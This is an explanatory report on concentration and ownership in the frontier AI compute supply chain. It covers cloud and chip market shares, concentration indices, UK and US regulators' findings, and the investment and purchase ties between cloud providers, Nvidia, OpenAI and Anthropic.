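# Ownership and Cost Transparency Rules for Companies That Supply Frontier AI Compute

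## Who supplies frontier AI compute and how concentrated the supply is

Frontier AI compute is the specialised chips, data centres and cloud services that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, own very little of the hardware they use and mostly rent it from a small group of cloud companies. Several of those cloud companies also build rival models, own shares in the developers they supply, and sell the developers' models to their own customers. Rules on ownership and cost transparency would require suppliers to disclose these ties, limit them, or forbid suppliers to use them against competitors. The case for such rules rests partly on how few suppliers there are, and that number depends a good deal on which market is measured.

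### The four layers and the basic terms

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, describes the AI supply chain as a stack of four layers, each dependent on those below it. The bottom layer is chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. These are chiefly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), with Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium as the main in-house alternatives. Cloud companies form the second layer, installing the chips in data centres and renting them out. Model developers, the third layer, use that capacity to make AI models. The top layer is the applications people use, such as chatbots, coding assistants and AI features in search engines.

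Cloud companies sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented servers, storage and networks, and platform as a service (PaaS), which adds tools for building software on top of them. Analysts often group the two because they are hard to separate in practice, and treat finished applications as a separate category.

A model developer that rents compute pays for the use of servers full of AI chips, the fast network that joins thousands of those chips into one machine, and data storage. It uses this capacity for experiments, for training new models, and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure is enough electricity for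 roughly 1.5 million average American homes. In 2025 OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between research and inference. Cloud contracts commonly include a spending commitment, a minimum amount that the customer must pay whether or not it uses the service.

A compute provider is any company that sells access to such computing power. The three largest, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI also counts Oracle and Meta as hyperscalers, although Meta has no cloud division. A neocloud is a smaller cloud company that specialises in renting out AI chips; CoreWeave is the best known. Two firms are affiliates if one controls the other or both have the same controlling owner. Control means the power to direct a firm, and many laws presume it above a fixed shareholding such as 25%. Google DeepMind is therefore an affiliate of Google Cloud,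 while Anthropic, in which Amazon holds a minority stake, is a customer of AWS and becomes an affiliate only if that stake amounts to control.

A company is vertically integrated when it operates at several successive layers of the supply chain. Google is the clearest case, since it designs chips, rents them out, trains the Gemini models and uses those models in its own search engine. Amazon and Microsoft also have their own chip programmes and model teams, though Epoch AI judges those model teams to be well behind Google's. Companies that develop models can also become compute suppliers. SpaceX, which bought the model developer xAI in 2026, now rents spare data-centre capacity to outside companies, including Anthropic and Google.

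Some proposals to regulate these companies would cap ownership of compute providers or require its disclosure. Others would require providers to keep separate accounts for each line of business, justify the prices used in dealings between affiliates, and publicly disclose prices and commitments. A neutrality rule would require a supplier to serve all customers, including its own affiliates, on the same terms. Structural separation goes furthest, forbidding one owner from holding two specified lines of business. Ramzanali has drafted sample US legislation covering separation, neutrality, moving data between clouds, foreign ownership and customer identity checks. Regulators have so far asked for less. The final decision in the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) recommended inquiries that could lead to conduct rules for Microsoft and AWS. The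 European Commission is close to naming both companies' cloud units as "gatekeepers" with special duties.

### Shares at each layer

Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Google is the second-largest supplier, mostly for its own use.

The cloud market shares most often in the news are 28% worldwide for AWS, 21% for Azure and 14% for Google Cloud, as reported in CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* (30 November 2026). Those are first-quarter figures. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports third-quarter data from the market analysts Synergy Research Group, which put AWS at 26%, Microsoft at 19%, Google at 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, in a market worth $168 billion for the quarter.

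These shares cover much more than frontier compute. Synergy counts IaaS, PaaS and hosted private cloud, so the total includes a bank's customer database as well as a cluster that trains a model. AI-specific services make up only about a third of the total, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

Chip ownership is a closer measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates it from chip makers' revenue, company filings, capital spending and analysts' reports. To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts each into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed at a standard kind of arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. For example, a million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs count as about 2.3 million H100s. Google alone holds the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and almost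 4 million of that comes from TPUs. Chinese companies together hold just over 5%. A later Epoch AI analysis found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Google ranks third by cloud revenue and first by AI hardware, but it isn't necessarily the largest supplier. Its chips also train Gemini, rank search results and choose advertisements, and nobody outside the company knows how much capacity is left for customers. Meta's chips are counted in the 71%, though hardly any of them are for rent. The estimates are also less precise than the percentages make them look. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the documentation for the data, explains that the group assigns ownership informally. Some data centres that it credits to a technology company may have other part-owners, often through a special-purpose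 vehicle, a company set up to hold a single asset or debt. Peak speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. No published series isolates the rental of large AI clusters to outside developers, the market that would matter most.

For the model layer the best comparable figures are again in computing power, this time by user.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Where it comes from |
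|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly parent company, some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own group |

The medians and intervals are from Epoch AI, and the intervals for the top two overlap so heavily that their order is close to a guess. Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If Google's 5 million is a quarter of the world's stock, the stock is about 20 million and the five account for about 30% of it. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share to grow, perhaps by a lot within a few years. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two that depend on rented machines, used about 2.9 million, so the buying side of this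 market is also unusually concentrated.

Applications are harder to measure because they range from chatbots to the AI that picks advertisements. User counts give a rough idea of the largest products. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and the Gemini app has also reached a billion users, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the cloud companies' results. Gemini belongs to Google, which is itself a compute provider, while OpenAI's product runs on rented machines.

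### Measuring concentration

The combined share of the top three firms is a popular measure of concentration, but it does not show how that share is divided among them. Ramzanali puts the three hyperscalers' share of the cloud market at two-thirds, compared with 68% for the top three firms in American fixed broadband, 63% in airlines and 35% in commercial banking. Three firms with 20% each would score the same as three with 58%, 1% and 1%, although customers would face very different markets.

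Competition authorities use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. A market of a hundred equal firms scores 100, one of five equal firms scores 2,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. If firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the index rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² replaces *a*² + *b*².

Based on first-quarter cloud shares, the three hyperscalers contribute 28² + 21² + 14² = 1,421 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares. The other 37% of the market belongs to firms whose sizes those figures omit. If these firms are all tiny, they add almost nothing. Synergy's fourth-placed company has about 4%, and if none of the others is larger than that, together they add at most 145, for a total of 1,566. Assuming only that none is larger than Google would give an unrealistically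 high ceiling of 1,894, with two more firms at 14% and one at 9%.

The third-quarter data name enough firms to do the sum almost completely.

| Firms, third quarter of 2026 | Share of each | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 26% | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19% | 361 |
| Google | 16% | 256 |
| Oracle, Alibaba | 4% | 32 |
| SpaceX | 3% | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | 2% | 12 |
| Twelve firms | about 1% | 12 |
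| Total | 90% | 1,358 |

Still smaller companies hold the missing tenth of the market, which can add only about 10 points to the total. Rounding matters more, because a change of half a percentage point in each of the three largest shares, up or down, moves the total by about 60 points.

Under their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. They presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. The index for the world cloud market is around 1,360, and it would stay below 1,800 even if AWS bought Oracle, which would add 2 × 26 × 4 = 208 points.

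The result changes with the market being measured. In chips, Nvidia's three-fifths share alone contributes about 3,600 points, twice the 1,800 threshold. In Europe, the CMA found that Microsoft and AWS each had between 30% and 40% of IaaS in 2024 and Google had between 5% and 10%. The three firms therefore contribute between 1,825 points (900 + 900 + 25) and 3,300. Ownership of AI hardware gives a middling result. Google's quarter contributes 625 points, and the other four large owners, which together hold 46%, add at least 529, for a minimum of about 1,150. However, that figure measures who owns the machines and only loosely reflects who competes to rent them out.

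There are two reasons to be careful with these scores. First, the thresholds exist to screen mergers, and a market can score below 1,800 and still serve its customers badly. Second, the index counts every firm as an independent rival. The table lists Anthropic separately at 2%, but Anthropic rents most of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which both own shares in it. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers, so two firms can earn revenue from the same machine. Because of such ties, there are fewer independent suppliers than the table shows.

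### What the UK regulators found

The annexes to the *Cloud services market study* (2023) by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, cover shares of supply, the hyperscalers' profits, discounts, and how often customers switch. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* describes how barriers to switching could in future let the leaders entrench themselves and avoid competing vigorously. Ofcom referred the market to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in October 2023. The CMA published its final decision on 31 July 2025, concluding that competition was not working well.

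The share figures above come from that decision, in which the CMA expected Microsoft and AWS to keep their leading positions. Less than 1% of customers change provider in a year. Some customers, mostly large ones, use several clouds at once, but even they tend to keep most of their spending with one main provider. The CMA attributed this to the fees that providers charge for moving data out, and to technical differences that force customers to rework their software and retrain their staff. It found that committed-spend discounts, in their current form, do not harm competition, because rivals can profitably bid against them. It reached a similar view on the free credits that large providers give new customers, but warned that this could change if the credits grew.

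The CMA tested whether cloud providers' returns exceeded their cost of capital, the return investors require from a business of that risk. A firm in a competitive market can exceed that benchmark for a while, but if it does so year after year, the likely explanations are market power or a lasting advantage that rivals cannot copy. The CMA's *Appendix E Profitability analysis* covers the worldwide cloud profits of the largest providers in the UK, narrowed to public cloud services where the data allowed. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for a number of years. The CMA did not measure an overcharge, but it illustrated what might be at stake by assuming that prices were 5% above the competitive level. UK customers spent £10.5 billion in 2024, so on that assumption they overpaid by 10.5 − 10.5/1.05, or about £500 million.

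It is doubtful how far any of this applies to frontier compute, because the switching figure describes ordinary businesses, and a developer that rents hundreds of thousands of chips under a negotiated contract is a different sort of customer. In mid-2025 the CMA itself treated AI servers as a side issue. It noted that they are no substitute for ordinary cloud infrastructure and that a small number of customers, mainly model developers, used them, and it concluded that AI had yet to change competition materially. It regarded Microsoft, AWS and Google as strong in AI servers and everyone else as significantly weaker. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports that cloud services specific to generative AI were growing at 165% a year by the second quarter of 2026, so the CMA's description of AI as a relatively small part of the hyperscalers' business now looks out of date. Steptoe's *UK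 Competition and Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* describes how the CMA has since narrowed the recommended inquiries into Microsoft and AWS, accepting voluntary commitments on cloud services and planning to investigate only Microsoft's productivity software.

Cloud profits have held up during the AI boom. *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison* (Qian, 2026) reports that AWS had an operating margin of about 38.7% in the third quarter of 2026, and IT Masters Mag reports that Google Cloud's margin rose from 23.7% to 36.2% in a year. Unlike the CMA's measure, these margins compare profit with sales and don't account for the large sums invested in data centres, so a high margin is compatible with an ordinary return on capital.

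### Evidence that the market is contested

Falling prices would be the best sign of competition, but the evidence is mixed. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that prices for some cloud services had risen in recent years while others had fallen. It thought a more competitive market would produce more consistently competitive prices.

AWS lost three points of cloud market share in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Google gained three as its revenue grew 103%. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows that the three leaders' joint share rose from 61% to 63% between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025. A year later it was back at 61%, and the three firms' contribution to the concentration index had fallen from 1,410 to 1,293 over that year. Customers are moving their new spending, but mostly from one hyperscaler to another.

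The newcomers are the neoclouds and SpaceX, which took about 3% of the market in the year it launched its cloud service. CoreWeave's revenue grew from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. The five largest listed neoclouds had revenue of about $18 billion over the latest twelve months, up from some $3 billion in 2024, according to Dagens PS's *Neocloud-jättarna är tungt belånade*, a Swedish article based on reporting by The Economist. That is around 3% of the $558 billion cloud market over a similar period. Neoclouds run 1.5 to 2.5 gigawatts of data centres, compared with 20 to 24 for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, but they are doubling their capacity roughly every year.

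It is unclear whether the neoclouds will still be independent rivals in five years. The same five companies carry about $61 billion of loans, four times as much as a year earlier, and none makes an operating profit. CoreWeave spends about a quarter of its revenue on interest. Nvidia has helped neoclouds buy its chips to widen its own customer base, and some of the neoclouds' best customers are the large cloud companies, which rent from them when their own data centers are full. Haranas reports that John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and the market to consolidate. Because neoclouds depend on their largest supplier for finance and on their largest competitors for orders, they put some pressure on prices, but less than their growth rate implies.

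Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, roughly 70% of the stock is less than a year old, so a leader's older machines do little to protect its position, and shares could change very quickly. During 2024 and 2025, however, the biggest owners gained ground, as the five American companies went from 63% to 71%. This is probably the strongest evidence against treating shares of the hardware as easily contested, though it predates the growth of the neoclouds and SpaceX in 2026.

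Model developers avoid relying on one cloud provider. OpenAI uses Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and now SpaceX. Developers also have a wider choice of chips. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimates that Nvidia's share of leading developers' future computing agreements has dropped to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge*. One developer told the bank that getting its models to run on GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in that kind of chip, once took six to twelve months and now takes three days, because newer AI models do the engineering. If that experience is typical, the cost of leaving Nvidia has fallen sharply, and a three-fifths share gives it less power over customers than it did two years ago. However, the three-day figure comes from a single developer, and the 39% estimate covers future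 agreements rather than deliveries.

Much of the business Nvidia is losing goes to Google. Parekh (2026) reports in the technology newsletter *AI* that in October 2026 OpenAI said it plans to buy Google's TPUs, and that Oracle became the first large cloud company outside Google to offer them. Developers can rent TPUs from Oracle instead of Google, but the chips still come from Google, which trains its own AI model, Gemini.

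## How compute suppliers and model developers invest in and buy from each other

Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, rents it computing power, sells its Claude models to AWS customers for a fee, and builds AI models that compete with Claude. Google and Microsoft do the same, and Microsoft also has older ties with OpenAI. Most of what outsiders know about these contracts comes from a study for which an American regulator compelled the companies to hand over documents, and from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public.

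### The Federal Trade Commission's study

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions and produce documents, even when it has no enforcement case in mind. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. It asked for the agreements and side letters between them, the strategic reasons for each deal, any rights over the partner's decisions, and senior managers' analyses of the effect on competition. It also asked how willing each company was to supply others. The companies sent material until September 2024, and in January 2025 the agency released a staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

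The law protects trade secrets in such studies, so staff anonymised or blacked out much of what they found. Many findings concern "at least one" provider without naming it. The report is good evidence that a given right exists in at least one of the three partnerships (Microsoft-OpenAI, Amazon-Anthropic and Google-Anthropic), but weak evidence of how common that right is.

Staff listed publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. The cloud providers held significant equity, and staff confirmed from internal documents that several partnerships also had a revenue share, which entitles the provider to part of the developer's sales. According to press accounts that staff cited, this included sales the developer made directly through its own programming interface. Some of the companies had considered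 the possibility that the provider would buy the developer outright.

Providers had modest formal influence over developers. At least one provider's executives had the right to consult with or advise the developer, and at least one provider got advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

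In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. In a circular deal like this one, a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. A supplier can get much the same result by investing cloud credits instead of cash, because credits are prepaid rights to use its service and have no value elsewhere.

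If Amazon paid in the full $4 billion and got all of it back as cloud revenue, the service would cost roughly $2.45 billion to provide at AWS's recent operating margin of about 38.7%, so Amazon would get a $4 billion stake for $2.45 billion. That discount depends on having machines that would otherwise stand idle. If Amazon could have rented them to someone else at the same price, it gave up $4 billion of other sales and paid full price for its shares. AI chips were very scarce in 2023, so the second case is probably closer to the truth, and Amazon gained a large customer with a long contract.

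One provider said publicly that separate teams had decided on its investment and the cloud contract separately, but staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One provider listed the large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. Another reasoned that it risked little, because it could resell the infrastructure or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

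Some contracts gave the provider exclusivity or preferential treatment. OpenAI had used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider since 2019. Parity clauses are milder and require the developer to treat the provider at least as well as it treats others or itself. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud, or keep substantially better models on its own service to attract customers.

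The providers also learned about their partners' businesses and technology. At least one received its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends. Another planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Some companies placed engineers inside each other's teams, and one respondent called these engineers the main way technical knowledge passed between the companies. One provider described the partnership as a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs, which is useful because providers must choose chips and data-centre sites years ahead. All three providers also run platforms where customers can choose among many companies' models, and at least one used data on those choices to make business decisions. A competitor can therefore see demand for a developer's models if the developer sells there, even without a partnership.

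In return, some developers received discounts significantly larger than certain advertised ones, such as the discount of about 56% that Google publicly offered on some GPU rentals for a three-year commitment. Staff did not study what other big customers negotiate in private, so it isn't clear that the partners paid less than an unaffiliated customer of the same size would have. The developers also gained engineering support, access to the cloud providers' business customers and a say in the design of new chips.

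Switching cloud providers is slow and expensive for a model developer. OpenAI was apparently still moving its software to Azure in December 2020, 17 months after its first deal with Microsoft. A developer that builds on Amazon's or Google's own chips has to change both cloud and chip if it leaves, although this has been less true of Google's chips, called TPUs, since Oracle decided to offer them.

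### Scarce chips

The most direct evidence on access comes from the 2023 shortage. One provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods to train or adapt models but could not sign long contracts. A provider also complained in an internal document that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, and mentioned hoarding. Developers told reporters they were waiting months for chips, and one said that access was impossible without an existing contract or advance payment.

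From this, FTC staff inferred that the partnerships' large compute needs may at times have left providers with too little capacity for other developers. Staff did not identify any start-up whose chips went to a partner instead, and they did not know whether the provider's capacity for start-ups had improved since.

A provider might have served its partner first because it owned shares in it. It might equally have given priority to the largest and longest contracts, as sellers with limited supply tend to do, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have been among the first served anyway. The documents fit both explanations. The difference matters for the choice of rule, because a limit on shareholdings would not stop a provider from favoring customers with the largest and longest contracts.

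### The commissioners' objections

Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, two of the FTC's five commissioners, voted to publish the study but dissented from its fifth section, where staff listed possible effects on access to chips, switching costs and sensitive information. Each joined the other's statement.

Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, thought the FTC's study added valuable insights from company documents. But he considered about a year's work on three partnerships between five companies too little to support broad conclusions, and he advised readers to skip the fifth section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He wanted the FTC to ensure that big technology companies did not control AI innovators in order to blunt a competitive threat, but warned against regulation that could strangle the technology early.

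Holyoak (2025) shared these concerns in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She added that contracts between cloud companies and developers might contain terms or design requirements that shape consumer products in ways that restrict speech, and suggested that the agency could look at this in future.

Ferguson's criticism is fair but limited. Staff wrote that analyzing competitive effects was beyond the report's scope, and the fifth section repeatedly uses "might" and "could". Neither commissioner disputed the report's account of the contract terms.

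### Anthropic's shares and notes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, covers some of the same partnerships two years later, with names and amounts. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", have the same economic rights but no votes. They generally become Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust can choose a majority of the board. Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

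Part of the money came in as convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares, usually on terms that become more attractive as the company grows. Until the exchange, the holder is a creditor and normally ranks ahead of shareholders in a bankruptcy. A rise in Anthropic's value makes the notes more valuable to the holder and more costly to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic position in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, about $72 billion of which came from changes in the value of notes and similar instruments.

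Published figures for Amazon's stake in Anthropic range from about 9% to 14.7%, depending on which shares are counted. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, based on a mid-November amendment, gives Amazon 14.7% and Google 13.7% of the shares in issue after the offering. Bloomberg had earlier calculated about 9% for Amazon, as published in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, by dividing by every share that could come into existence, including those from notes and options. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. The cap probably uses a base closer to Bloomberg's, which would explain how Amazon can hold 14.7% of the shares in issue without exceeding it.

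Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its notes, but it chose not to waive the cap, so part of its interest remains debt. An ownership rule could therefore put Amazon's stake at zero, 14.7% or 23.8%, depending on whether the rule counted votes, shares or economic exposure.

Press reports also differ on how much Amazon has invested in Anthropic. Hindustan Times gives about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more to come under certain conditions. NDTV Profit gives $13 billion, with an option on another $20 billion. Both add up to $33 billion, so the reports probably differ on whether a $5 billion payment has already been made. An announcement by GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and one of the lead investors in Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, lists $5 billion from Amazon. NDTV Profit also mentions up to $15 billion of further financing in $5 billion instalments, but this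 is probably the rest of the $20 billion, not an addition to it.

Amazon releases the instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones in computing capacity. These terms explicitly link investment to cloud purchases, whereas in 2024 FTC staff had to infer such links from internal documents. Google can instead tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix, which are further down the supply chain, also joined the May round.

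### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's October filing lists minimum payments that it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. According to Hindustan Times, these are $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that an amendment a week later raised Google's minimum to $121.3 billion and the total for the three from $269.4 billion to $276.2 billion.

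Under the Amazon contract, as Mint's *Explained* describes it, Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If it had bought only $80 billion of services by April 2036, it would owe Amazon another $30 billion. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. The cloud providers have obligations too, because they are paid only as they deliver the capacity.

These three are a minority of Anthropic's suppliers by value. In the November amendment it reported $895.4 billion of contractual obligations in total, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount. The largest cloud contracts are these:

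| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Shareholder; resells Claude; builds Gemini |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Builds rival models |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Shareholder and noteholder; resells Claude; builds rival models |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion together | Neoclouds that rent out Nvidia chips |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Investor; resells Claude; builds rival models |

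The SpaceXAI figure is from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The payments run into 2029 and reach about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is ready. They go to a company that trains competing models. The amount for the two neoclouds is from thezvi's newsletter commentary on the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Some figures are minimums and others are maximums, so the order of the rows is approximate.

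Critics of circular deals suspect that suppliers are funding the purchases they then book as revenue. Anthropic's accounts give this limited support so far. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in about $3.9 billion more cash than they used. Customers' payments were therefore covering its computing bill, which *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) puts at $8.95 billion for those six months.

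Anthropic's commitments are much larger than that bill. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five biggest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year at that pace, and it must also cover partner fees, salaries and other costs. If growth stalls, Anthropic will have to pay suppliers with its investors' money, and some of those investors are the suppliers. These dealings are hard to trace in the companies' accounts. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) checked 18 of Anthropic's ties against its partners' 2026 filings and found only four that both sides named.

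### Selling through a competitor

Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reports that these sales produced 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The 48% share comes to about $7.8 billion of $16.29 billion in revenue.

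The fee that cloud platforms keep on Anthropic's sales is probably rising. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), based on a confidential draft, puts 2025 sales through Amazon and Google at about $2.16 billion and calculates that the platforms kept some $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If all of that went to the three clouds, they kept about 35 cents per dollar. The true rate may be lower because the group includes other partners, but those partners would have to account for more than half of the increase to bring the clouds back to 16 cents.

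The cloud companies earn money from sales of Claude but keep all the revenue from their own models, so they have reasons to promote both. Anthropic warns investors of this, calling the cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and cautioning that they can see its prices and commercial terms. It also describes the arrangement as an advantage, because the clouds' sales forces reach businesses that it could not easily reach alone.

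### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began as the closest of the three the FTC studied but has since loosened. Microsoft built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI in 2020, supplied all of OpenAI's cloud computing, and had a right to a share of its profits, up to $92 billion according to press reports. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that the company had the people, computing power, data and intellectual property rights to continue the work alone if OpenAI disappeared. By October 2024, according to press reports, OpenAI's leaders were complaining that Microsoft was not supplying servers fast enough.

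Microsoft's exclusive supply arrangement with OpenAI ended in January 2025, when Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity. OpenAI could then go to another supplier only if Microsoft declined to provide the machines. In October 2025 the two companies announced a broader agreement as OpenAI reorganised into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, then worth about $135 billion, and kept rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It gave up the right of first refusal, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

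Microsoft in effect gave up a veto over OpenAI's other suppliers in exchange for OpenAI's commitment to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI could then sign with any supplier, but the commitment left it with less to spend elsewhere. A rule that banned exclusivity clauses but ignored spending commitments would not have covered this deal.

### Nvidia's stakes in its customers

Nvidia, which does not run a large general-purpose cloud, has bought shares in CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda, which buy its chips and rent them out. It bought another $2 billion of CoreWeave stock in January 2026. CoreWeave also disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to buy, until April 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. This kind of promise makes lenders more willing to lend CoreWeave money to buy Nvidia's chips.

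Nvidia has a similar interest further up the supply chain. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity running on Nvidia hardware. Anthropic now also rents Nvidia chips from Nscale and Lambda. Nvidia owns shares in Anthropic and in both of these suppliers.

Nvidia supports the neoclouds to widen its customer base, because the hyperscalers design chips that could replace its own. It holds minority stakes in the neoclouds, which borrow far more from lenders than Nvidia has invested. Nvidia probably has more power over them through deciding who gets new chips first than through its shares.

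### Who owns a data centre, and who pays if demand falls

Companies increasingly put each new AI data centre into a special-purpose vehicle, which owns the asset, borrows against it and leases it to the company that uses it. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is a large example. Under the structure Meta described in October 2025, a joint venture owns the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, at an expected cost of about $27 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Bond investors, led by Pimco, provided much of the money. The venture does not own the chips, which Meta pays for separately.

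Meta rents the buildings for an initial four years and can extend. If it leaves, the owners must find another tenant for huge, specialised buildings. To make that risk acceptable, Meta guaranteed part of the property's value for the first 16 years, up to a limit. Meta therefore keeps most of the debt off its balance sheet but bears much of the risk. If demand fell and it left early, Meta would take the first loss, followed by Blue Owl's investors. The bondholders would lose money only if the guarantee and the owners' capital were not enough.

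Such a vehicle can also hold chips. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises reporting by Fortune, describes a $63 billion deal of 26 October 2026. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs. The new company will own the equipment and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027.

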